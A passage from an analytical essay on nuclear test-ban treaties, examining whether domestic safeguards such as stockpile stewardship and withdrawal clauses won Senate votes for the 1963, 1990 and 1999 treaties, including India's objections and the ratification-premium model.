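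The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made a similar case in its August 1997 report *End Run*, which drew on newly declassified parts of the Energy Department's stewardship plan. According to the Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program*, the council argued that an explicit aim of the plan was the capability to design advanced new types of weapon without testing them, and that this would undermine the intent of the CTBT. The treaty's preamble describes an end to nuclear explosions as a way of constraining the improvement of nuclear weapons and "ending the development of advanced new types".

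The department replied that stewardship was necessary to keep the stockpile safe and reliable, and would lead only to minor modifications of existing weapons. Robert Bell, a White House arms control official, had said in July 1996 that the government was not looking for "technological alternatives to build new weapons types". He accepted that the treaty would rule out opportunities to create such types.

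The department and the council could both be right, because the department was describing what it intended to build and the council was describing what the laboratories would be able to design. Official documents support the council's claim that preserving design skills was an aim, but they do not show that the laboratories could use those skills to produce a new warhead that the military would trust. Tarter, Livermore's director, doubted that his laboratory could do so without a test.

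Mello, Lichterman and Weida predicted that the laboratories would introduce changes they could not test, that confidence in the stockpile would fall, and that people who wanted to resume testing would have a better argument. In that case, Safeguard A would create a demand for the tests it was supposed to make unnecessary. Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026) repeat the warning in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* and call stewardship a "work-around" that gives the United States the advantages of testing without the explosions.

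### India's objection in Geneva

Foreign governments have no say in American safeguards, but they can object to what the safeguards pay for. India did so at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiated the CTBT and could forward a text only by consensus.

The India Environment Portal's *in focus 48* reported that India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, wanted a treaty with "no loophole". Early in 1996 she proposed a commitment to a timetable for nuclear disarmament and explicit language against improved weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. Neither proposal was adopted. On 20 June she told the conference that the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" were shaping the treaty more than the needs of disarmament. Iran's representative said that a ban allowing simulations and subcritical tests was not comprehensive. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains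 on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) summarises both speeches.

When India rejected the final draft on 20 August, Ghose named subcritical testing, advanced computer simulation and laser ignition as technologies that would lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons (UN release, republished by ScienceBlog, 1996). Laser ignition was the purpose of the new facility at Livermore.

Holum had already given the American answer on 1 August, when he told the Conference on Disarmament that nobody could verify a ban on calculations or non-explosive experiments. He promised that stewardship would not give the United States the means to build new types of weapon. He insisted that the choice was between "this treaty and no treaty at all", since further talks would not produce a better one. He pointed out that the United States had given up its own proposals to allow very small nuclear explosions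 and an easy exit after ten years.

The point about verification is strong, because inspectors can look for signs of an explosion but cannot tell what a physicist is calculating. The promise about new weapons was weaker, because other governments had to take it on trust while American documents referred to preserving the ability to design them. JASON warned in 1994 that other nations might see stewardship as an attempt to keep developing "ever more sophisticated" weapons. Prager and Córdova Carrizales add that some American policymakers defended the test ban because it would freeze the technological lead the United States had gained from its own tests, which is close to what Ghose was complaining about.

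India also had its own reasons for refusing. RFE/RL (1996) reported that Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty only to keep its nuclear option. Ghose had been open about that interest in her June speech, saying that India could not accept restraints on its capability while other countries refused to give up their weapons, and mentioning its neighbours' weapons programmes. India tested in 1998 and, according to Mello, Lichterman and Weida, cited the American stewardship programme as one justification.

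Pakistan's position suggests that the laboratory exemption did not by itself make the treaty worthless to countries that were not recognised nuclear powers. In June, its ambassador, Munir Akram, complained that the draft would ban only some tests, because others were subcritical and could not be verified, according to a United Nations (1996) press release. But on 1 August, Pakistan said that even with these shortcomings, a treaty would significantly help restrain the development of nuclear weapons (United Nations, *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996).

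After India vetoed the treaty in Geneva, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which voted on it on 10 September. The next day, in the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), Indian diplomats said they still wanted a comprehensive treaty and would press for the phased elimination of nuclear weapons. But the ban cannot take effect without India's ratification, and the laboratory work that helped make the treaty acceptable in Washington gave India a reason, or at least a respectable pretext, to stay out.

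Prager and Córdova Carrizales compare three policies open to the United States now. They think a return to testing with little or no stewardship would probably be worse than the present policy of stewardship without tests, because it would encourage other countries to test. They would prefer to continue without tests and reduce the stewardship programme to one that kept the weapons safe and secure but gave up a little assurance that they would work exactly as designed. They recognise that many people in the weapons complex would strongly resist this. In the 1990s, a president who wanted the laboratories' support for the treaty faced the same resistance.

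## The case that no safeguard can replace testing

Opponents who wanted the United States to stay free to test also disliked the safeguards. Unlike the disarmers, who feared that the laboratories would learn to improve weapons without exploding them, these opponents thought that only explosions could settle some questions about a weapon, however much Congress spent on laboratories. They also expected politicians to neglect their promises after winning the vote, and feared that a rival would test in secret, or prepare to resume testing openly, while American skills declined.

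### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Their main example was the first long pause in testing, which no treaty required. The United States stopped after 30 October 1958 and the Soviet Union after 3 November, while the two governments negotiated a ban.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and set off 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. One was the largest bomb any country had ever exploded. These figures come from the foreword to the US government's official history, Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). The Soviet government had clearly planned the series. A US official estimated that it had probably begun logistical preparations that spring and had worked vigorously on weapon designs since 1958, according to a record reprinted in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Kennedy complained that the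 Soviets had prepared to test while they were negotiating.

The United States had meanwhile dismantled most of what it needed for testing in Nevada and the Pacific. It held a small underground test on 15 September (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*) but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962 (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*). The foreword calls the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly".

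Opponents also concluded that faults in the weapons could go unnoticed without tests. Bailey and Scheber write in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2011), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, that American scientists believed the stockpile was healthy during the pause because they saw no sign of trouble. When testing resumed, they found serious problems in four warhead designs. John Foster, who ran Livermore in 1963 and later directed research at the Pentagon, testified that "surprises came with almost every test". Bailey and Scheber add that the laboratories had lost many experienced designers and struggled to replace them.

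Much of this account relies on the word of Foster, who opposed the LTBT in 1963, wrote the foreword to the official history and reviewed drafts of the 2011 study. Fulbright's point that the laboratories' total staff grew during the moratorium complicates the account of lost designers, although a larger staff could still have contained fewer people who knew how to run a test. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes the moratorium as fragile from the start because the weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume testing.

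Supporters of safeguards could accept nearly all of Ogle's history and still draw the opposite conclusion, because the United States had entered the moratorium without a firm commitment to stay ready to test, and Safeguard C was meant to supply one. The history was itself a result of Safeguard C, since the official in charge of readiness under it suggested that Ogle write a guide for anyone who might have to resume testing quickly. Opponents doubted that a democracy would keep paying for such readiness. Foster wrote in 1985 that the Soviet Union could secretly prepare an elaborate test series, whereas the United States was "severely self-constrained".

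### Teller and the generals in 1963

Two years after the Soviet restart, Edward Teller told senators that signing the LTBT had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be "an enormously greater mistake", according to Time. In a television interview on 1 September 1963, summarised by Past Daily, he repeated that missile defence required atmospheric tests. He also thought the treaty might destroy the NATO alliance, because its wording would make it harder for the allies to support one another.

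A safeguard could not easily answer Teller's point about missile defence. Underground tests could improve a warhead, but they could not show how a defensive system would perform when warheads exploded in the air around it. Readiness to resume atmospheric tests would help only after the treaty had collapsed, and Teller wanted that knowledge before then.

Among the Joint Chiefs, only General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force expressed much doubt in public. He told the senators that the treaty had net military disadvantages and that he thought he "would have been against it". Time reported that he was troubled that the country had no effective missile defence and had not developed a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons. But he was willing to go along because the negotiators had already initialled the text. General Power, his successor at Strategic Air Command, had been less accommodating in his closed testimony.

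McNamara answered that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior", with warheads in the tens of thousands, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. In the debate printed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a supporter said that every witness except Teller thought the advantages outweighed the risks. That overstated the agreement, since Foster also opposed the treaty. But McNamara's argument was strong in 1963, when the United States could still test its warheads underground.

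### What only an explosion can show

The CTBT would end underground tests as well, so in 1999 opponents could argue that it threatened the weapons the country already had. Helms made this case at length on 8 October, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999). He said that a third of the weapon designs that entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases only a test had revealed the problem.

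Helms thought that ageing would make matters worse, because plants rebuilding old warheads could no longer obtain some of the original materials or repeat some of the processes. A rebuilt warhead would therefore differ slightly from the one designers had tested. He cited the W52 and W68, two warheads that the United States had tried to remanufacture on the basis of simulations. In tests, both exploded with much less force than experienced designers had predicted.

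Helms was also concerned about safety. Only one of the nine warhead types in the stockpile had every modern safety feature, and the W62 had none. He said that engineers could not add several of these features, such as fire-resistant plutonium cores, without testing the altered weapon.

James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense and Secretary of Energy, was the argument's most authoritative advocate. He told the Armed Services Committee that confidence in the arsenal would inevitably decline without underground tests, according to the Arms Control Association. He was particularly critical of a ban with no end date, and he pointed out that stewardship would not be fully operational for another ten years. The decline might be tolerable for a decade, but under a permanent ban it could continue indefinitely. Biden told the Senate that Schlesinger had also said the country did not need to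 test at present and that he doubted it would need to in future. If so, Schlesinger objected mainly to giving up the option permanently.

Bailey and Scheber explain how such a decline could go unnoticed. Before 1992, the laboratories certified a weapon after tests showed that it worked. Now they certify it if the available evidence gives no reason to think it will fail. The study quotes Stephen Younger, a former head of the weapons programme at Los Alamos, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed the arsenal could last indefinitely without tests. He expected small repairs and ageing to add up until the old test results no longer described the weapons. The country would then have to test, design sturdier weapons or accept less confidence in its arsenal.

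Siegfried Hecker gave the best reply, in a letter that Biden read to the Senate. Hecker reported several problems since 1992 that Los Alamos would once have investigated with a nuclear test. Instead, its scientists had used calculations, non-nuclear experiments and old test data, and Livermore had checked their work. He was confident enough in the results to certify the stockpile, and said he would have refused otherwise. Helms cited the same kind of problem as evidence that the country needed to test. Hecker's experience shows that such problems did not always require a test, but he could not promise that the next one would be as manageable.

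### The laboratory directors on 7 October

Both sides claimed the support of the three laboratory directors, who appeared before the Armed Services Committee on the same day as Energy Secretary Bill Richardson. Richardson expressed confidence in stewardship, but the directors said the country was entering "uncharted waters" and nobody could guarantee success. The committee's chairman, John Warner, remarked on the inconsistency.

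Warner asked when the new tools would be ready to do the job. Carl Levin, a Democrat who supported the treaty, later asked whether the directors would rely on stewardship instead of tests if the safeguards were in place. Senators read their answers into the Congressional Record the next day:

| Director | When the tools would be ready | Whether stewardship could replace tests |
|---|---|---|
| John Browne, Los Alamos | In the best position between 2005 and 2010 | Yes, with sustained resources and Safeguard F |
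| Bruce Tarter, Livermore | Agreed with Browne | Yes, if he could rely on Safeguard F |
| Paul Robinson, Sandia | In 10 to 20 years | Would "accept it as a substitute" for tests in certifying weapons |

These answers don't go as far as the common summary that the directors supported the treaty. Levin asked Robinson whether he was "on board in terms of this treaty", and Robinson answered that he was on board with stewardship. Tarter told Levin that he could testify only to what stewardship could do, and that the treaty was the senators' job. According to Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, Robinson had also warned that the non-nuclear parts of today's weapons would eventually become obsolete and impossible to reproduce.

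Sessions noted that the directors worked for the executive branch and had agreed only after much pressing, at a hearing where the Energy Secretary also testified. Biden replied that he hoped nobody was suggesting the scientists would change their testimony to please the president. On 8 October the directors issued a joint statement through the Energy Department. They repeated that there could "never be a guarantee", but said they were confident that a fully supported programme would maintain the deterrent without tests. They added that Safeguard F provided for withdrawal if it did not.

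Warner pointed out that the country would depend largely on data from old tests until the tools were complete. Biden answered that the programme was already working and that the new machines would replace less capable ones. He also teased both parties, saying that Republicans trusted scientists to shoot down incoming missiles but not to look after warheads, while many Democrats believed the reverse.

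Warner and Arlen Specter differed most over how much certainty a senator should demand. Warner wanted evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before supporting the treaty. Specter, one of the four Republicans who voted for it, asked only whether the country would be safer with it or without it. He recalled in the Congressional Record (1999) that Warner had privately told him the hearings gave adequate grounds for a vote either way.

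### Whether a president would use Safeguard F

In their answers, the directors relied heavily on Safeguard F, under which the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if officials lost confidence in a critical weapon. Opponents thought the safeguard covered too little and that a president would be very reluctant to use it.

Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, raised the first objection on the day the directors testified. In *Why the Administration's Stockpile Stewardship Will Harm the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent*, Spring (1999) pointed out that Safeguard F covered only a weapon's safety and reliability. A warhead could be safe and explode exactly as designed, yet be useless against a new kind of target. If another country built stronger missile silos or put its missiles on mobile launchers, the military might need a new weapon, but Safeguard F would not cover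 that need.

Spring did not think rewriting the safeguard could fix this problem. Keeping weapons effective against changing targets requires new designs, and he thought new designs require tests. A promise to leave the treaty whenever the military needed a new weapon would amount to admitting that the country would eventually leave. This is the strongest objection to safeguards in general, because limiting new weapon designs is one of the treaty's purposes.

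Supporters could reply that other countries would face the same limit. Helms rejected this, arguing that the United States had usually developed new warheads in response to changes in defences against bombers and submarines, which a test ban does not restrict. But the treaty's withdrawal clause is broader than Safeguard F, and a new military threat could be grounds for withdrawal.

Bailey and Scheber also expected politics to delay a return to testing. They thought a president who wanted to test would face "intense domestic debate and international pressure", and that the formal steps of withdrawal would cause further delay. In the study's foreword, James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, and Keith Payne compared the CTBT with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They thought the need to leave that treaty had become obvious, but doubted that the United States would have left as soon as it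 did without the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The comparison supports their claim about delay, but it also shows that a president can withdraw from a major arms treaty when he wants to. Leaving a test ban might be harder, because the president would have to announce that an American weapon could not be trusted, and allies who depend on the weapon would hear this. A president might prefer to retire the weapon or keep it despite the doubt.

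Safeguard F also depends on laboratory directors being willing to report bad news. According to the study, the Energy Department tried to fire one director over his 1999 testimony, and a clause since added to the laboratories' contracts lets the Energy Secretary remove any director. The study does not show that a director has softened a certification as a result. The rule in the 1999 conditions on reporting dissent to Congress would have offered some protection.

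### Promises after the vote

Paul Robinson had accepted stewardship in 1999. But in January 2010, by then retired from Sandia, he said that the safeguards for testing treaties had a "half-life" of about a year and that governments "abandoned" them "entirely" after about three half-lives.

Bailey and Scheber argue that a treaty's supporters back a safeguard because it helps to win votes while the Senate is considering the treaty. Afterwards the safeguard is a yearly expense, and many of the people who voted for the treaty never wanted the weapons programme that came with it. The treaty's opponents can complain about neglect but cannot take back the ratification.

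Robinson's formula oversimplifies, since the United States promised in 1963 to keep testing underground and did so for almost three decades. The study's claim that safeguards lack the force of law is truer of Clinton's announcement than of the binding conditions of 1999, though neither could compel Congress to fund the safeguards.

Supporters also reply that the neglect Bailey and Scheber describe took place under a voluntary moratorium, after the Senate had rejected the treaty, so refusing to ratify had not protected the laboratories' budgets. Bailey and Scheber acknowledge that the safeguards were tied to the moratorium and were supposed to apply whether or not the Senate approved the treaty. They also quote the laboratory directors' judgement in 2010 that new plans excluding nuclear tests offered "an acceptable level of risk", but doubt that the money would last.

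Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, was equally sceptical. The Obama administration had promised to invest more in the weapons complex while seeking votes for the New START treaty, but Spring noted that the work had barely begun. The administration had also ruled out new warheads and new military capabilities, so he thought more money would not produce the arsenal the country needed.

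### A rival that tests in secret

A loss of American skill would matter less if every other country suffered it too. But Bailey and Scheber thought that the United States would observe the zero-yield standard strictly while others cheated or read the treaty more loosely. They estimated that a country could hide a test of one or two kilotons, perhaps more, by muffling the explosion in an underground cavity. Hecker had told Kyl that tests of one to ten kilotons would be adequate for most designs, so the two ranges overlap.

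They also cited a discovery at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American specialists who observed the site's closure learned of 26 tests that outside monitors had missed in the 1970s and 1980s, each reportedly below a kiloton. One of the specialists believed the tests had been used to develop a new type of very low-yield weapon.

Even a militarily useless test would train the people who ran it. The study quotes Livermore's director as saying that the laboratory had only 18 employees with underground testing experience relevant to the current stockpile, and that all but one could already retire. A rival that tested secretly for 20 years would still have such people and a working test site if it then decided to test openly.

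Safeguards D and E were commitments to improve monitoring and intelligence, but opponents replied that detecting a suspicious event would not be enough. The United States would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to send inspectors. Bailey and Scheber estimated that an inspection would take at least 11 or 12 days to arrange, while some of the most useful evidence would fade within about two weeks. The suspected country could also refuse entry.

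Defence Secretary William Cohen and the military leaders who supported the treaty in 1999 conceded that some low-yield tests might go undetected, but said they would not be militarily significant. The Soviet tests in Kazakhstan took place before the treaty's monitoring network existed. Without a treaty in force, nobody has a right to request an inspection, and a rival can test openly without breaking a ban.

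Opponents considered that last risk acceptable because the United States would be free to respond with its own tests. They believed no safeguards could make up for losing that freedom. In 2011, rather than ask for better safeguards, Spring urged senators to have Obama take the treaty back and announce that the United States would never ratify it.

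## Did safeguards win votes?

Safeguards could not win over senators who agreed with Baker Spring, because they thought no promise could make up for losing the freedom to test. But a treaty needs only two-thirds of the votes, so safeguards can still get it through by persuading less certain senators. The three test ban votes don't show directly whether this happened, because safeguards accompanied all three treaties and there is no vote without them for comparison.

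*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) proposes a detailed theory of how concessions turn into votes, which can suggest what else to look for. It starts from the old saying that only Richard Nixon could have opened relations with China, because few people would suspect a known anti-communist of being soft. The paper argues that a dove, a politician who would rather spend less on the military, could also make such a deal but would have to concede more. The "ratification premium" consists of the additional concessions, or side payments, that a president seen as soft on defence must make to get an arms treaty approved.

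### Why senators doubt a dove

Their model has three American players. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator casts the deciding vote, like the 67th senator in Medalia's account. The third player, whom they call the endorser, is a senator with expert knowledge of defence who is usually more hawkish than most colleagues. The president and the endorser know whether the treaty is safe, meaning whether the other country will comply with it. The pivotal senator can only estimate the odds.

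Each player judges a level of military effort by the same formula:

(1 − m) + g·m/(m + f)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the player's country spends on the military, and *f* is the share that the rival spends. The term (1 − m) is what remains for civilian use. The fraction m/(m + f) is the country's share of whatever the two are competing for, such as influence or territory, and *g* is how much the player cares about that share. A higher *g* means a more hawkish player.

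Suppose both countries spend a fifth of their resources on the military, so that m = f = 0.2. If a player makes a small cut in *m*, each unit cut frees one unit for civilian use, but the player loses g·f/(m + f)², or 1.25g. The gain and the loss are equal when *g* is 0.8, so a player with a lower *g* gains by cutting even if the rival cuts nothing, and a player with a higher *g* loses.

The difference matters when a president brings home a treaty. Take a dove with a *g* of 0.6, a hawk with a *g* of 1.0, and a treaty under which both countries cut their effort to 0.15:

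| Player | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the player's country cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.6) | 1.100 | 1.150 | 1.107 |
| Hawk (g = 1.0) | 1.300 | 1.350 | 1.279 |

Hawks and doves both prefer a treaty that the rival obeys to no treaty. If the rival cheats, a hawk is worse off than without one, but a dove is still slightly better off. A hawkish president would therefore sign only a treaty that he expected the rival to obey, so his signature is evidence to the pivotal senator that the treaty is safe. A dovish president might sign either way, so his assurance is much weaker evidence.

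These numbers illustrate the formula, not the complete model. In their mathematical appendix, Kreps and colleagues also require *g* to be more than four times *f*, so that no player would want to spend more in response to a rival's cuts. With *f* at 0.2, this requirement rules out the dove in the example. The complete model can include doves if the home country spends more than its rival. If *m* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.2, for instance, players with a *g* between 0.8 and 1.25 meet the requirement and would still gain by cutting alone.

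### Why a bought endorsement can persuade

If the pivotal senator always approved a dovish president's treaties, the president would be encouraged to submit unsafe ones, so the senator has to reject some. An expert who endorses only safe treaties can remove the senator's doubt about whether a treaty is safe. But a hawkish expert may also dislike a safe treaty because its cuts are too deep. The president can then settle for a more modest treaty, risk a vote without the expert's endorsement, or offer the expert something in return for it.

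Kreps and colleagues argue that even when other senators know the president won an endorsement with concessions, they can learn from how large those concessions were. An expert who knows that a treaty is safe wants compensation only for cuts that go too deep. If the treaty were unsafe, the same expert would also want compensation for the danger, and so would demand more. Moderate concessions therefore suggest that the treaty is safe, while very large ones suggest that it may not be. This means a president can't rescue every treaty by offering more, because beyond a certain point the concessions make the endorsement worthless.

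A more dovish president has to concede more to senators because he wants deeper cuts. The concession is usually military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict, because a senator who endorsed an arms treaty in exchange for an unrelated favour would have trouble convincing anyone that the country was safe. The president may decide that the treaty isn't worth the concession.

A safeguard can work this way, but it is also meant to make the treaty less risky. In the model, the payment only compensates the expert, whereas better sensors or a working test site would reduce the danger for everyone. So a senator might vote for a treaty because of its safeguards, without hearing from any endorser. That possibility is closer to Medalia's argument that bargaining changes what senators are voting on.

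### Two Republicans and two Democrats

Kreps and colleagues tested their theory on two pairs of agreements about long-range nuclear weapons, each with one Republican and one Democratic president:

| Agreement | President | Main concessions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber and other defence spending | Senate approved both parts by 88–2 |
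| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Increase of about 4 percent in defence spending | Carter gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| Moscow treaty (2002) | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost none | Senate approved it unanimously in 2003 |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years | Senate approved it by 71–26 |

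SALT I, the result of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited missile defences and froze the construction of certain missiles. The Joint Chiefs and Nixon's Defense Secretary asked at the last minute for new weapons in return, and Nixon agreed. He gave up little by agreeing, because he had already requested extra money for the Trident submarine. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway" what the Chiefs wanted.

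Carter had a harder time with SALT II. He had spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons and had cancelled the B-1, which his Secretary of State thought had made him look soft. A White House official calculated in November 1978 that he would have to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. After failing to get the support of Henry Jackson and Howard Baker, the Republican leader, the administration turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat respected on military matters. Another senator explained that Nunn mattered because most senators had no time to master the subject, so "you look around for somebody you can trust".

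Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. Carter refused at first, then gave way in stages and announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December 1979, which still did not fully satisfy Nunn. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter abandoned the ratification effort. Kreps and colleagues cite a historian's judgement that the Senate would have approved the treaty in mid to late August. Nobody can check that, and an approval in August would have been little evidence of the effect of Carter's main concession, because he had not yet made it.

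George W. Bush's treaty with Moscow called for each side to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade. John Kerry said it was as "flimsy" a treaty as the Senate had ever considered because it had no inspection system of its own. Bush's officials replied that the inspections under an older treaty would be enough, and no senator voted against the new one.

New START limited deployed warheads to 1,550 and had its own inspections. Kreps and colleagues thought its terms were similar enough to those of Bush's treaty that it should have passed as easily. But many Republicans distrusted President Obama. Jeff Sessions argued that someone who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator, which is close to the reasoning in the model.

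Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons programme when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010. He acknowledged that some modernisation was necessary but said this went further than he would have preferred. The administration aimed the offer mainly at Jon Kyl, whom other Republicans had in effect authorised to bargain for them. White House officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. After Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence.

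Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won endorsements from Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, and several former officials from Republican administrations. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and received 71, so the concessions were decisive if at least seven supporters would have voted no without them. That seems likely, given how openly Republicans had tied their support to the money, but the former officials' endorsements came in the same weeks and may have persuaded some of the same senators.

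### What the model leaves out

These cases support the idea that senators demand more from a Democratic president than from a Republican one for a similar treaty. But neither pair includes a test ban. Kreps and colleagues list the three test ban votes in a table of arms control treaties but don't examine the bargaining behind them.

They also deliberately exclude the concessions a president makes to the Joint Chiefs. They regard the Chiefs' support as necessary but not always sufficient, and study what senators demand in addition. This exclusion is a serious limitation for test bans, because the safeguards began as the Chiefs' own demands.

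A president can also make concessions at home by seeking less in the treaty itself. In *Politics over Promise*, a study of the domestic obstacles to arms control, Steven Miller (1984) noted that Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads in SALT I, at least partly because the military strongly opposed it. The easy vote on SALT I came after the military had kept one of the weapons it cared about most, so Nixon may have conceded more than his list of concessions suggests.

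Kennedy did much the same. According to Miller, he wanted a comprehensive ban but could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to support one, and he settled for a limited ban because he did not think the Senate would approve a treaty without their support. The dispute with Moscow over inspections was also an obstacle to a comprehensive ban, so the Chiefs' support might not have been enough. But if Miller is right, Kennedy's largest concession was to leave underground testing out of the ban, and the four safeguards were a further concession. Clinton made no comparable concession in 1995, when he chose a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

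Miller's argument also makes the Chiefs' public testimony harder to interpret. He observed that they had generally supported completed agreements because presidents had already met their demands. Most of the bargaining was over by the time they testified, so senators heard that the Chiefs supported the treaty but learned less about what presidents had conceded to get that support.

### 1963: one leader and fifteen votes

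The best evidence that safeguards won a vote is that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, decided to support the LTBT after Kennedy's letter. According to the Congressional Research Service, winning his support also secured "that of the Senate".

Dirksen fits the model fairly well. He came from the other party, he had influence with doubtful colleagues, and Kennedy's promises were public. One of them, to expand underground testing beyond earlier plans, was a real concession. But Dirksen was not a defence specialist. Kreps and colleagues identify Henry Jackson, who was known as one, as the crucial endorser in 1963. If Jackson mattered more, the important question is how the safeguards affected him.

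It is also unclear how far the letter changed Dirksen's mind. He had helped to suggest it, which a senator determined to vote no would have had little reason to do. He may have already wanted to vote yes and been looking for a way to justify it. In that case, the safeguards would still have given him political cover, but they would not have changed his opinion of the treaty.

The claim that Dirksen brought the rest of the Senate with him is much harder to support. The treaty had 14 votes to spare, so the assurances were decisive only if at least 15 of the 80 senators in favour would otherwise have voted no. Vance Hartke cited them when he announced his vote, but he and Dirksen make only two. In late July, before the Chiefs listed their safeguards, officials had already predicted at least 80 votes. Either the safeguards made little difference to the total, or the officials were assuming that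 Kennedy would satisfy the Chiefs.

The second explanation is more plausible, because the Chiefs' opposition could have defeated the treaty, and they dropped their opposition only on condition of adequate safeguards. The safeguards probably won most of their votes indirectly, by keeping the Chiefs from testifying against the treaty. But the Chiefs also gave great weight to the treaty's political benefits, so the safeguards were only part of the reason they changed their position.

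### 1990: a vote that shows little

The vote on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) is weak evidence that senators traded votes for safeguards. The Senate attached safeguards and no senator voted against the treaty, but there is no sign that any would have voted against it without them. The safeguards declaration was also softly worded and required little.

The result is consistent with the ratification premium, because a Republican president won approval with few concessions. But Republican presidents also signed the TTBT and its companion treaty in the 1970s. Both treaties waited well over a decade for ratification, until negotiators had improved the verification terms that Reagan, another Republican, had doubted.

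### 1999: a price nobody negotiated

The CTBT's defeat looks like strong evidence against the idea that safeguards win votes. The Senate accepted Clinton's six safeguards without dissent, but the treaty fell 19 votes short. A defender of the idea could answer that Clinton aimed them at the wrong people. He settled them in 1995 with the Pentagon and the laboratories in mind, two years before he sent the treaty to the Senate. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that nobody negotiated with senators about these safeguards or other conditions that might have satisfied the sceptics.

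Clinton had made concessions to the Joint Chiefs but not yet to the senators. Because he was a Democrat facing a Republican Senate, the theory of Kreps and colleagues suggests that the concessions needed for ratification, which they call a premium, would be large. Nobody knows whether he could have found concessions that enough Republicans would accept.

In their model, Kreps and colleagues also assume that the treaty and the safeguards offered to win votes for it either both take effect or both fail. But in 1999, senators could keep stewardship and the yearly certification without the treaty, so the offer gave them little reason to vote for it.

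The model also depends on an expert who knows whether the treaty is safe. In 1999, part of the doubt was whether American scientists could maintain the warheads for decades without testing them, and the laboratory directors did not know. A hawkish senator who endorsed the treaty might have reassured colleagues about the risk of cheating, but could not have told them how stewardship would turn out.

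### Other explanations for the defeat

Party hostility is the explanation with the most obvious support. About three-quarters of the Republicans who voted on the LTBT supported it, compared with 7 percent for the CTBT. Bower (2008) wrote in a conference paper, *An Invitation to Struggle*, that many conservatives saw the treaty as a chance to punish a president they despised, months after the Senate had failed to remove him in an impeachment trial. Robert Smith, one of the senators who blocked a delay, told the Senate on 12 October that postponement would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that."

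The procedural vote the next day supports the same conclusion. Every Republican voted with Lott, including those who had just asked for a delay, so party loyalty evidently mattered more to them than getting one.

A Senate with a Republican majority had approved another of Clinton's arms treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, by 74 votes to 26 two years earlier, in April 1997, so hostility can't explain everything. Bower compares the two cases because they had the same president and many of the same people on each side. Clinton had to withdraw the convention in September 1996, shortly before a scheduled vote, because it was clear he would lose. He then campaigned for it personally, made concessions on how the country would carry it out and reached a separate compromise with Jesse Helms, who had been holding it in committee.

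Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, quietly won over undecided colleagues in 1997, and Bower considers him arguably the most important person in that effort. In 1999 Lugar announced that he would vote against the test ban. The two cases fit the idea that a treaty needs a trusted endorser, but they do not show what would have persuaded Lugar in 1999.

The comparison also has flaws. Republican administrations had negotiated the chemical weapons treaty, the chemical industry lobbied for it, and American law already required the destruction of the country's chemical weapons, so voting for it meant giving up very little. The campaign and the concessions also happened at the same time, so the case can't show which mattered more. Some of the concessions also served a purpose other than winning votes, since the compromise with Helms helped get the treaty out of his committee.

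Bower and Kimball both blame the test ban's defeat on Clinton's failure to build support for it early enough. By Kimball's account, the administration prioritized enlarging NATO in 1998 and never appointed anyone to coordinate support for the treaty. The impeachment and the war over Kosovo took up the first half of 1999. Clinton began a serious public effort only in the last days before the vote. A month after the defeat, his administration announced a task force to work with senators on their concerns, which Kimball thought it should have created two years earlier. Kimball had campaigned for the treaty, so he had reason to blame tactics before the treaty itself, but the sequence of events supports his explanation.

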